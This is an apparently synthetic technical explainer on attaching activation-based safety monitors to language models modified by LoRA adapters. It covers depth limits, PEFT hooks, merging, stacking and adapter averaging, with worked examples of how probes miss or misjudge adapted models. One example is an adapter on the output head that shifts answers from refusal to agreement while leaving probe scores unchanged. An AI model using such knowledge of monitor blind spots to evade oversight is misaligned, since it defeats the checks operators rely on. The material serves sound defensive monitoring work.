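# Where internal monitors should attach in models modified by low-rank adapters

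## Low-rank adapters, activations and internal monitors

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small set of extra weights that changes a large language model's behaviour without changing its original weights. Developers use adapters to specialise one base model for many purposes, such as writing code in a particular style, assisting with legal work or handling a customer's own documents. An internal monitor is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and raises an alarm when they resemble those produced by, for example, harmful requests. Engineers usually build the monitor on the base model. When it runs on the adapted model instead, it may be reading a part of the computation that the adapter does not affect, or a part that the adapter has changed so much that the old alarm threshold is no longer suitable.

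### The transformer block

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stack in terms of a residual stream, a running vector for each token that every block reads from and adds to. A block has two parts. Its attention layer moves information between tokens, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. If h is the residual stream entering a block, the block computes

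a = h + Attention(h), and then h′ = a + MLP(a),

apart from a rescaling step before each part. At any depth, then, the residual stream is the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, and an addition persists unless a later layer cancels it.

Most of a block's weights are in linear layers, each of which multiplies a vector by a matrix. Many current open models, including the Llama and Qwen families, have seven linear layers per block.

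| Linear layer | Input | What its output does |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key | Residual stream | Sets how much each token attends to each earlier one |
| Value | Residual stream | Supplies the content that attention moves between tokens |
| Output | Attention-weighted sum of values | Adds to the residual stream |
| Gate, up | Residual stream | Forms the MLP's wider inner vector |
| Down | The MLP's inner vector | Adds to the residual stream |

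Only the output and down projections write directly to the residual stream. Changes to the other five projections reach the stream through one of these two.

### The adapter

Ordinary fine-tuning alters a layer's weight matrix W₀. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing W₀ and training a correction beside it, so that an input x gives the output

y = W₀x + (α/r)BAx.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. Matrix A compresses the input x to r numbers, the bottleneck activation Ax. Matrix B expands those numbers to the size of the layer's output, and the layer adds the result, scaled by α/r, to W₀x. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes. Hu and colleagues start A at random values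 and B at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model before training.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072, which is 1/128 as many (about 0.8%). Their product BA is still a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so it can change all 4,096 output numbers, though only along 16 independent directions. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 and corrected only the query and value layers, which cut the file needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes. Because each version adds so little storage, a provider can easily end up using one monitor for a hundred adapted versions of the same base model.

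An adapter can add its correction to any linear layer, and the layer it modifies is called an insertion site. Hu and colleagues studied only the attention matrices. In *Where to Insert LoRA Adapters*, Raschka attributes the common habit of adapting only the query and value matrices to one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, which covered two datasets and did not test the MLP. He contrasts it with the 2023 QLoRA paper, in which matching full fine-tuning on Llama 7B required adapters on every linear layer in the blocks. Both placements remain in use. According to *LoRA*, Hugging Face's guide to adapters in its PEFT library, query and value are the default, and a single setting extends the adapter to all linear layers except the model's output layer. Another setting, `layers_to_transform`, limits the adapter to chosen blocks.

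Some options in the same library depart from the equation above. One divides α by the square root of r instead of r, which at rank 16 makes the correction four times as strong for the same α. Another trains the layers' bias terms along with the adapter, and the initialisation method OLoRA changes the base weights before training begins. With either of these last two, switching the adapter off does not restore the base model, so comparing the adapted model with the base model requires a separately loaded copy of the original.

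An adapter can stay separate while the model runs, be merged into the base weights, or share the model with other adapters (stacking). According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the Transformers library can hold several adapters in memory over one frozen base model and switch between them by name.

### The monitor

Building an internal monitor means choosing an attachment point, a readout and a threshold.

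The attachment point is the place in the forward pass, a single run of the model over its input, where the monitor takes its activations. A full description names the vector, the block and the token. In Undercurrent, an open-source library for running monitors on live traffic (Khatri, 2026), users specify these in a configuration file, along with the classifier that receives the activations. Attachment points vary between studies. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, after blocks at six depths. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) reads it at every token, as it enters selected blocks.

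The readout turns activations into a score. Most often it is a linear probe, which computes

s = w · h + b

from an activation h. The direction w and the offset b come from training on labelled examples, so the score measures how far the activation lies along one learned direction. A prompt has many tokens, and the monitor has to combine them somehow. Averaging works poorly on long inputs, where a few harmful sentences drown in the rest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, therefore score each token, smooth the scores with a moving average and keep the highest value. Alfano and colleagues replace the linear formula with a small recurrent network of about 350,000 weights that carries a memory of earlier tokens.

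Another readout is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. If a feature is active on malware, for example, an engineer can use its strength as the score. Researchers usually train the dictionary on one model's activations, but *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) trains it on the activation difference, which is the adapted model's activation minus the base model's at the same point on the same input.

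*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines the whole monitor as a function that returns 1 when the score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. An output of 1 raises an alarm, which might block the request or pass it to a check that uses more resources.

### Ranking and operating point

At its threshold, a monitor has a false-positive rate, the share of benign inputs it flags, and a true-positive rate, the share of harmful inputs it flags. Together these rates are its operating point. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen benign one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

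Suppose a monitor scores five benign and four harmful prompts and flags any prompt that scores above 6.5. An update to the model then raises every score by 3.

| | Benign scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | False positives | True positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 5, 7, 8, 9 | 0.95 | 0% | 75% |
| After | 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 8, 10, 11, 12 | 0.95 | 40% | 100% |

The harmful prompt scores higher than the benign one in nineteen of the twenty possible pairs both before and after, so the AUROC is 0.95 each time. But the operating point has moved a long way. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same pattern when they kept probes and thresholds fixed and replaced the model with a later public version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved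 by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. On a million benign requests, that increase would raise the number of false alarms from roughly 10,000 to 150,000.

Even without an update, AUROC can mislead because it averages over false-positive rates that no deployer would accept. Cunningham and colleagues call it unreliable at low false-positive rates and use a version that covers only rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale that gives more weight to the lower rates.

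### Why deployers use activations

The main attraction of probes is that they add little computation, because they reuse activations that the guarded model has already produced. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku takes about 25% extra computation. In their 2025 experiments, linear probes did about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, with almost no added computation.

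Laboratories have since deployed probes in production. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Because the probe triggers a second check instead of a refusal, it can run at a higher false-positive rate than a monitor that blocks outright. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues found that using a probe and passing only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produces fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their work informed the probes that now monitor user-facing versions of Gemini.

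In the newest example, Alfano and colleagues at the company Reflection AI set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in hacking-related sessions, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%. With the probe running on an additional graphics processor, the main model's output slowed by 0.6% at 64 simultaneous users.

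Alfano and colleagues trained that probe on activations from Beam, the model it monitors. Duan points out that a text filter moves easily from one model to another, but a monitor of this type does not, because it depends on how one particular model arranges its activations.

### Two questions about an adapted model

A frozen monitor is one that engineers fit on the base model and then use unchanged on the adapted one. Whether it can be trusted there depends on whether it reads activations that the adapter has influenced and, if so, whether its old calibration still fits them.

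Suppose a model has 32 blocks, with an adapter on the query and value layers of blocks 21 to 32 only, and a linear probe reads the residual stream after block 10. The adapter changes nothing before that point, so for any given text the probe receives the same activations as on the base model and returns the same score, and its calibration still fits exactly. But the adapter could make the model help with malware, and the probe would not receive the activations in later blocks that produce this behaviour. As the model generates an answer, its own words return as input and pass through block 10, but the probe can react to them only after the model has written them, and only as it would if a user had typed them.

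Another linear probe reads the residual stream after block 28, where the adapter has already acted. If the activation difference at that point is δ, the score becomes

w · (h + δ) + b = s + w · δ.

Suppose w · δ equals 3 on every input. The ranking stays the same, but false alarms rise from none to 40%, as the second row of the table above shows. This probe reads the right activations but has the wrong threshold. If w · δ instead varies from input to input, harmful and benign scores can start to overlap, and then AUROC falls too and resetting the threshold is not enough. In Duan's tests, LoRA often worsened the ranking, lowering a frozen probe's AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases.

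An obvious check after installing an adapter is to rerun the old benign prompts and see whether the false-positive rate has changed, but this can miss a badly placed probe. The probe after block 10 would always pass because the adapter doesn't change the activations it reads. Its fault is where it is attached, which recalibration can't fix. The probe after block 28 would fail the check, although in this example it needs only a new threshold.

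## What each attachment point can register

Let x be the vector that reaches a linear layer in the base model. In the adapted model, earlier adapters may already have changed that vector, so call it x′ there. If the layer has an adapter of its own, it returns

W₀x′ + ΔWx′, where ΔW = (α/r)BA.

A layer with an adapter outputs W₀x + ΔWx, where W₀ is the base model's weight matrix, x is the layer's input, and ΔW is the adapter's update written as one full matrix. The first term differs from its value in the base model only because earlier adapters change x, and the second is what the local adapter adds. Monitors usually attach at one of five points, the last of which is the logits, the scores for each token in the vocabulary that the model uses to pick its next token.

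| Attachment point | Reading in the adapted model | Adapters that can affect it | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base layer inside the adapted module | W₀x′ | Earlier ones only | W₀x′ + ΔWx′ |
| Whole adapted module | W₀x′ + ΔWx′ | Earlier ones and the local one | Same |
| Bottleneck | Ax′ | Earlier ones, and the local A but not B | No reading |
| Residual stream after block L | Everything added up to block L | All those in blocks 1 to L | Same |
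| Final logits | One score per vocabulary token | All | Same |

In a minimal example, a model has two blocks, each a single linear layer that acts on vectors of two numbers. Both frozen weight matrices are the identity, so the base model returns its input unchanged. The input is (1, 0). Adapter 1, in the first block, adds (0, 2) to it, so the second layer receives (1, 2). Adapter 2, in the second block, has A = (0, 1) and B = (3, 0), with α/r = 1, so it triples the second number of its input and adds the result to the first. Its bottleneck activation is 2, it adds (6, 0), and the whole module returns (7, 2). The frozen base layer inside that module returns only (1, 2).

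### Inside an adapted layer

Engineers usually take readings with a hook, a piece of code that copies or edits a module's input or output during the forward pass. In PEFT, an adapted layer consists of several modules, so what a hook copies depends on which module it is attached to. Hugging Face's *Quicktour* explains that PEFT replaces each targeted layer, in place, with a new layer that wraps the original. In *custom lora module*, which is code derived from PEFT's own adapter layer, the forward function first calls the base layer, then adds each active adapter's scaled output. A hook on the base layer's output therefore copies only W₀x′, while a hook on the wrapper's output copies the full sum.

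A reading from the wrong one of these modules looks plausible because it has the right number of dimensions, falls in the usual range of values, and varies sensibly from prompt to prompt. It is identical to the base model's reading at the first adapted layer, but at later layers it changes when the engineer switches the adapters on, because x′ carries the effects of earlier adapters. A better check than switching the adapters on is to hook the wrapper and the base layer in the same forward pass and subtract the base layer's output from the wrapper's. The difference should be ΔWx′. If it is zero for every token of every prompt, the local adapter is inactive, merged or untrained, or both hooks are on the same module.

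There are two easy ways to attach a hook to the base layer by accident. An engineer may register the hook before loading the adapter, so it stays on the original layer when PEFT wraps it. Or a script may search the model for every module of PyTorch's standard linear type, which finds the base layer, A and B but misses the wrapper because it is not of that type. Looking up the layer by its original name, such as `q_proj`, after loading the adapter returns the wrapper.

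What a hook registers also depends on the library and its version. PEFT's present design dates from a change by the developer BenjaminBossan (2023). Before it, many adapter layers computed W₀x′ directly from the weight matrix without calling the original layer, so a hook on that layer would not have run. In torchtune, PyTorch's fine-tuning library, the adapted layer holds the frozen weights itself and returns the complete sum, so there is no inner layer to hook by mistake. In *base linear*, part of the model-serving program vLLM, the wrapper bypasses the base layer's forward function, so a hook there may never run.

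A monitor on the residual stream avoids this problem. PEFT wraps the linear layers but not the block that contains them, and the block returns its output only after every wrapped layer inside it has run.

The bottleneck takes the least compute to read. At rank 16, it has 16 numbers per token, while the residual stream has several thousand. These numbers measure how far the input lies along the directions the adapter responds to, and nothing else in the input affects them. But they do not measure the adapter's effect, because B has not yet been applied. Before training, for instance, B is zero, so the adapter contributes nothing even though the bottleneck values are nonzero.

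The individual numbers in the bottleneck have no fixed meaning either. For any invertible r by r matrix M,

(BM⁻¹)(MA) = BA,

so two adapters can make exactly the same update and have quite different bottleneck activations. A probe trained on one adapter's bottleneck will not generally work on another's. There are also a great many bottlenecks: an adapter on all seven linear layers of 32 blocks has 224, and each covers one layer.

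### How depth limits a reading

A model computes its blocks in order, so the residual stream after block L depends only on the tokens, their input embeddings, and the weights of blocks 1 to L. For a fixed sequence of tokens, adapters in later blocks cannot change it. This is why the probe after block 10 missed the adapter in blocks 21 to 32.

Attention to earlier tokens does not remove this limit, even though those tokens have already passed through the whole model. When block 10 attends to an earlier token, it uses a key and a value that it computed from that token's stream as it entered block 10. Software normally caches these keys and values to avoid recomputing them, but each block has its own cache, so nothing that block 20 computed can reach block 10 through the cache.

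During generation, the only route left is through the tokens the model has already written. Each token, chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000, carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the residual stream after block 20 holds thousands of numbers per token.

Likewise, a reading taken between a block's attention layer and its MLP can reflect adapters on that block's attention layer but not on its MLP. Alfano and colleagues read the stream as it enters a block, while Duan reads it after the block. At block 20, Duan's choice includes the effects of that block's adapters, and Alfano and colleagues' choice leaves them all out.

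Block numbers can change. One PEFT option builds a deeper model by repeating blocks, and each copy gets its own adapter. In the example in Hugging Face's LoRA guide, a model with blocks 0 to 4 becomes one with seven blocks, in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. A probe fitted on block 4 and attached by number would read the second copy of block 2.

The depth rule limits what a reading can contain, but a change that is present at a given depth may still be hard to recognise there. *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters* (Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The researchers trained a 24-block model on English and then adapted it to German, French, Hebrew and Arabic. Most of their experiments used an older kind of adapter, a small network after each block's MLP. To see how the output took shape, they converted the residual stream at each depth into a ranking of likely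 next tokens. Tokens of the new language remained rare among the top ten through most of the model and became common only in the last two blocks. LoRA produced a similar pattern. Removing the adapter from a single block usually did little harm, but removing it from either of the last two raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, above 100.

A monitor at two-thirds of that model's depth would have missed the adapters that mattered most, but it could still have detected changes in the middle blocks. From a small number of activation values, a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy whether an adapter had altered the representation at a given layer. The choice of language is also a somewhat special case, because it concerns which words the model outputs, and a model could plausibly determine that later than whether to help with a harmful request. Even for language, the pattern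 did not hold in mBERT, a model already trained on 104 languages, where tokens of the new language made up as much as 60% of the top candidates by the middle layers.

### Queries, keys and the output head

An adapter on the query or key layer acts only through the attention weights. For token i, the attention layer computes a score for each token j up to and including i,

score = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where q is a query, k a key and d their length. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer returns the weighted sum of the value vectors.

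Suppose a token attends to two tokens whose values are (2, 0) and (0, 2). If their scores are equal, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the result is (1, 1). An adapter on the query layer that raises the first score by 1.1 shifts the weights to about 0.75 and 0.25, and the result becomes about (1.5, 0.5). The value vectors stay the same, so a monitor on the value layer would not register the change. A monitor on the whole query module would, as would one on the residual stream after that block.

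Some changes to queries and keys have no effect beyond their own module. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1. In these cases, a monitor at the query module could raise a false alarm, because the reading there changes but the computation downstream does not.

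A changed query alters the attention result for its own token, whereas a changed key or value can alter the result for every later token that attends to it. A monitor that reads only the last token of the prompt can therefore detect an adapter's effect on earlier tokens, if attention has carried that effect to the last token by the depth where the monitor reads.

The opposite case is the output head, the final linear layer, which turns the last residual stream into logits. Because an adapter there acts after every block has finished, it could make an answer more likely to open with agreement instead of a refusal without changing the score of any residual-stream probe on the same text. In PEFT, developers have to name the output head explicitly to put an adapter there.

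An exception can arise in the many models that use a single matrix for both the output head and the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. According to Hugging Face's LoRA guide, PEFT by default treats an adapter on the head as separate from the embeddings even when the two share weights. With the option `ensure_weight_tying` on, it keeps adapters on both and ties them. The update then changes the vectors that enter the first block, so every reading in the model can change.

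The logits are the only one of the five points that can reflect an adapter in any position, since every adapter either comes before them or acts on them. They still miss some changes, because an adapter can alter the key and value that a token leaves for later use without changing the prediction at that token. The logits also register an adapter's effects only to the extent that they affect the next token, so a monitor that reads them loses much of the detail that makes activations useful.

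### Merging

Merging replaces the frozen weight with W₀ + ΔW. In exact arithmetic the module's output does not change, because matrix multiplication distributes over addition:

(W₀ + ΔW)x′ = W₀x′ + ΔWx′.

If every module returns the same vector as before, the next one receives the same input, and so on through the model. A monitor on whole modules, the residual stream or the logits can therefore stay where it is, and its readings will differ only by small rounding errors. This applies to adapters that act on every token. PEFT does not allow merging an adapter that acts on only some of them.

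The other two attachment points do not survive merging as well. The merged model computes (W₀ + ΔW)x′ in one step and never computes the bottleneck activation Ax′, though the adapter's weights may stay in memory. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, `merge_adapter` keeps a copy of them so that users can undo the merge. The modules for A and B remain in place, but the forward function calls only the base layer, so a hook on the bottleneck never runs and raises no error. If the monitoring software treats a missing score as a low one, it will report no problem.

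A hook on the base layer has the opposite fault, because the base layer now holds the merged weights and the hook copies the full output, including the adapter's contribution. In the two-block example, its reading changes from (1, 2) to (7, 2), although the model's answers do not change. A threshold set on either the merged or the unmerged model would be wrong for the other.

Merging can also overwrite the base weights that an engineer would use for comparison. In *TIL*, Bakshi (2025) loaded Llama 2 7B, added an adapter and merged it with `merge_and_unload`. Afterward, the original base model variable held the merged model, and PEFT's own function for retrieving the base model also returned merged weights. All 224 matrices that Bakshi checked differed from those in a freshly loaded copy of Llama 2. An engineer who subtracted the supposed base weights from the merged ones in that session would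 get zero everywhere and might conclude that the adapter had done nothing.

With a true copy of the base model, subtraction recovers ΔW. A singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits it into

ΔW = USVᵀ.

The columns of V are the input directions the update responds to, the columns of U are the output directions it writes to, and the diagonal entries of S are the strengths of each pairing. Since ΔW has rank at most r, at most r of these strengths are nonzero. Replacing B with US and A with Vᵀ gives an adapter with the same effect.

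Engineers cannot recover the original A and B this way because many pairs of matrices have the same product, which is also why bottleneck numbers have no fixed meaning. The decomposition cannot show how the training settings divided the update's strength between α/r, A and B either. If a developer merged several adapters into one layer, the decomposition gives only their sum. These limits may matter little for monitoring, because as long as the original update used its full rank, Vᵀx′ contains the same information as Ax′ in different coordinates. Engineers can therefore rebuild a bottleneck reading and train a new probe on it. To reuse the old probe, they would need the original A to convert between the coordinates.

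### Stacking

When two active adapters modify the same layer, PEFT adds both of their outputs to that of the base layer:

W₀x′ + ΔW₁x′ + ΔW₂x′.

Both updates act on the same input, so at this layer their contributions simply add up. In successive layers they do not, because the second update acts on a vector that the first has changed. With identity weights, as in the two-block example, the result is

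(I + ΔW₂)(I + ΔW₁)x = x + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x + ΔW₂ΔW₁x.

The last term is an interaction that exists only when both adapters are present. Adapter 1 alone turns (1, 0) into (1, 2). Adapter 2 alone changes nothing, because it responds to the second number of its input, which is zero here. Adding the separate effects predicts (1, 2) for the pair. The actual output is (7, 2), because adapter 2 responds to the 2 that adapter 1 supplies. The difference, (6, 0), is the interaction term. If both adapters were on the first layer, the output would be (1, 2), as the sum predicts.

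Suppose a probe's score is the first number of the output and its threshold is 5. The score is 1 for the base model and 1 with either adapter alone, but 7 with both, so the probe flags a harmless input. An engineer who tested the adapters one at a time would have seen no change in the score. If the sign of the probe's direction were reversed and the threshold adjusted to match, the same pair of adapters would make the probe miss a harmful input.

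Real models produce interactions in more ways than this example. Two adapters on the same query layer add exactly at that layer's output, but their effects on the attention weights do not add, because softmax follows. The MLP's activation function and the rescaling before each part of a block also prevent effects from adding. A single adapter with sites in many blocks interacts with itself, so doubling its strength may not double the shift in a probe's score. Validating a monitor on a stack therefore requires running the stack. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a provider that lets customers combine them freely cannot realistically test every combination in advance.

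### Combining several adapters into one

Developers also combine adapters by computing a single new one, which they can then use like any other. The obvious method is to average the A matrices, average the B matrices and multiply the results. For two adapters this gives

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

The average of the two updates is ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂). Averaging the A and B matrices separately halves the weight of each update and adds two cross terms, which map the inputs one adapter responds to onto the outputs the other writes. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that with unequal weights λ and 1 − λ, the updates get weights of λ² and (1 − λ)². If the two adapters have the same A or the same B, the shared matrix factors out and averaging the matrices separately gives the correct average.

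Suppose both adapters in the two-block example belong to the same layer. Adapter 1 can be written as A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 2). For the input (1, 0), the average of the two updates adds (0, 1), while averaging the A and B matrices separately adds (0.75, 0.5). The 0.75 comes from the cross term that feeds adapter 1's bottleneck into adapter 2's output matrix, and neither adapter produces it for this input.

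Dividing the summed matrices by √2 instead of 2 gives the real updates their correct weight, but it also doubles the cross terms. The same input now gives (1.5, 1). With N adapters, the divisor is √N. *Mostly Reading* (2026) gives the number of cross terms as N(N − 1), or ninety for ten adapters.

PEFT's function for combining adapters, `add_weighted_adapter`, offers methods of both kinds. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes how they work.

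| Method in PEFT | What it combines | Cross terms |
|---|---|---|
| `cat` | A and B matrices placed side by side | No |
| `svd` (the default) | The products BA | No |
| `ties_svd`, `dare_linear_svd`, `dare_ties_svd`, `magnitude_prune_svd` | The products BA, after removing some entries | No |
| `linear` | A and B separately | Yes |
| `ties`, `dare_linear`, `dare_ties`, `magnitude_prune` | A and B separately, after removing some entries | Yes |

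Only `cat` reproduces the weighted sum of the updates exactly. It stacks the A matrices vertically and sets the B matrices side by side, so that each B still multiplies its own A. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) uses the same construction for adapters to an image model. On three layers, the combined update differed from the weighted sum of its parts by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is rounding error. The new adapter is larger, since its rank is the sum of the old ranks, but it preserves the old bottlenecks. The first r₁ numbers of the new bottleneck are those of the first adapter, up to a constant factor, so a probe on them needs at most rescaling.

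The default method, `svd`, adds the products and then compresses the sum into a new pair of matrices. Unless the user sets a rank, it keeps the largest rank among the original adapters. Two adapters of rank 16 can have a sum of rank 32, in which case the default discards half of the sum's directions. This method introduces no cross terms, but the combined adapter is no longer exactly the sum of the originals, and its bottleneck has new coordinates.

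Researchers disagree about how much cross terms harm a model's performance. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that combining A and B separately typically lowered performance by more than 10% on average compared with combining the products, and *LoRA Merging with SVD* also attributes worse results to cross terms. *Mostly Reading* points out that one earlier comparison had also shrunk the real updates, as plain averaging does, so the cross terms were not the only difference. With the weights matched, cross terms still lowered scores by about ten points on a set of eight vision tasks, but they did no harm for adapters trained on documents. Four of nine comparisons on open-book tests showed a clear difference, and all four favoured the version with cross terms, by at most 0.035. The version without them had to discard part of the update to stay the same size, which may explain some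 of its deficit.

Before averaging adapters, *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) aligns them by decomposing each update with SVD and rotating the resulting directions to match a common reference. This prevents similar directions from cancelling merely because two training runs arranged them differently, but in general the product of the averaged matrices still contains cross terms that mix parts of different adapters.

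A combined adapter made with `linear` needs its own monitor validation, even if it performs its task well and both original adapters passed. Its cross terms make the model write in one adapter's output directions in response to inputs that only the other adapter would have picked up. Tests on the original adapters, separately or stacked, never exercise this connection.

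## Measurements of how adapters change a model's representations

The depth rule determines which adapters can affect an attachment point, but experiments are needed to find out how much a trained adapter changes the activations there and whether a readout built on the base model still works on them. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* reports the most detailed measurements so far. It warns of a "monitoring gap", in which tools trained on a base model's activations may not detect what an adapter adds. Its measurements are useful, but they do not establish that this gap exists.

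### Activation differences in Gemma-2-9B

One researcher trained four adapters for Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 42 blocks, on the same 10,000 instructions. The adapters had ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32, and each modified the query, key, value and output layers. The researcher then ran the base and adapted models on the same prompts, recorded the residual stream after six of the blocks, and computed the difference between each adapted model's values and the base model's.

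The researcher then reconstructed these activation differences with two kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 features. One kind came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the base model's full activations. The researcher trained the other kind on the differences, with a separate SAE for each rank and depth. The table shows results for rank 16. The error is the length of the difference minus its reconstruction, divided by the length of the difference, so an SAE that returned only zeros would score 1. CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

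| Block | Mean length of difference | Error, base-model SAE | Error, adapter-specific SAE | CKA, base and difference | CKA, base and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.3 | 2.38 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.998 |
| 18 | 65.9 | 1.27 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.979 |
| 22 | 86.8 | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.974 |
| 32 | 186.0 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.973 |
| 38 | 320.7 | 1.17 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.945 |

The difference grew about 18-fold from block 5 to block 38 at rank 4, and about 15-fold at rank 32. This growth alone does not show that the adapter matters more in later blocks, because residual streams usually grow with depth too and the study does not report the lengths of the whole activations. The last column is better evidence because it shows that the adapted activations move further from the base model's with depth, though they stay close throughout.

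Rank had surprisingly little effect on the length of the differences, which at block 38 were 321, 345, 321 and 331 for the four adapters, in order of rank. Higher ranks did activate more of the base-model SAE's features at that block, with 42 per token at rank 32 compared with 30 at rank 4.

In all 24 combinations of rank and depth, the base-model SAE's reconstruction was worse than all zeros would have been. The adapter-specific SAEs had errors between 0.34 and 0.65. The error is a ratio of lengths, so squaring it shows that even these SAEs missed 12% to 43% of the squared length.

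All the findings above are limited by the researcher's test prompts, on which the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model. A difference more than 300 units long had no visible effect on behaviour there, so the study cannot show which parts of a difference a safety monitor would need to detect.

### What the difference contains

The study equates the activation difference with BAx, the output of a single adapter. But the residual stream collects changes from every block, so after block L the difference is

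δ_L = (Δa₁ + Δm₁) + (Δa₂ + Δm₂) + … + (Δa_L + Δm_L),

where Δaₗ is the change in the output of block l's attention layer and Δmₗ the change in the output of its MLP. The MLPs in this experiment had no adapters. Their outputs changed anyway, because their inputs did. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the two quantities apart, with one symbol for the change in the hidden state after a layer and another for the vector ΔWx that LoRA adds at one matrix.

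At rank 4, BAx can vary along only four directions, whereas the differences in Gemma-2-9B varied along all 3,584 dimensions of the residual stream. An SAE trained on these differences captures both the adapters' output and the base model's response to it, so it does not isolate the adapters' contribution. It may well suit a monitor, though, because the base model's response is part of what the deployed model computes.

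### Why a large reconstruction error proves little

An SAE reconstructs an activation as

ĥ = Dz + b,

where z holds the feature strengths, D holds the feature directions, and b is a learned offset that it adds to every reconstruction. Google DeepMind fitted the Gemma Scope SAEs to whole activations, so their offsets and features suit vectors of that kind. A difference between two activations is a different sort of input.

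Suppose the SAE's offset b has length 40 and the difference has length 20, at right angles to b. If no feature is active, the SAE returns b, and the error is √(40² + 20²)/20, or about 2.2. With a difference of length 320, the same offset gives an error of about 1.01. The measured errors were also highest at block 5, where the differences were shortest. The offset is only one possible cause, but it can produce an error above 1 even when the adapter has had no unusual effect.

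A frozen monitor receives h + δ, not the difference δ alone, so the relevant test is to pass h and h + δ through the same SAE and compare the errors. The study does not report that comparison.

The high CKA between base and adapted activations does not show that the monitor will still work. CKA stays the same if the adapted model rotates all its activations together or shifts them by a constant, because the method subtracts the mean first and is unaffected by rotation. Either change can alter a probe's scores. For the probe whose scores all rose by 3 and whose false alarms went from none to 40%, CKA could have been exactly 1.

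### The comparison with random directions

For each feature in the adapter-specific SAEs, the researcher found the Gemma Scope feature with the most similar direction. The cosine similarity between the two averaged about 0.071. The researcher compared this with an expected value of 0 for random directions and concluded that the alignment is weak but real.

Zero is the right expectation for one random pair. The statistic, however, is the highest of 16,384 cosines. In 3,584 dimensions the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or 0.0167, and the highest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.98 standard deviations above the mean. Random directions would therefore give

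3.98 × 0.0167 ≈ 0.066.

The study's medians, from 0.0655 to 0.0671, are even closer to the roughly 0.0656 that random directions would give. A small group of real matches raises the mean to 0.071. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of the features, or roughly 40 to 100 per SAE, had a cosine above 0.3 with some Gemma Scope feature. A cosine of 0.3 is 18 standard deviations above chance.

For most features, then, the alignment is what chance would produce. The adapter's effects may lie along directions missing from the base dictionary, or many of the new features may never have learned anything. An SAE usually starts from random directions, and a feature that is never active in training may keep its initial direction. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the base model would help distinguish these explanations, and the researcher names that control as a priority for future work.

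The study's second comparison has a similar problem. It takes the 256 strongest directions of each dictionary and measures the principal angles between the two subspaces, which are 0° where the subspaces share a direction and 90° where they are perpendicular. The average was 73.7°, and no angle was below 20°. For two random subspaces, let c be the ratio of their dimension to that of the whole space, here 256/3584 = 1/14. In high dimensions the cosines x of their principal angles follow the density

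p(x) = √(m² − x²) / (πc(1 − x²)), for x from 0 to m, where m = 2√(c(1 − c)) ≈ 0.515.

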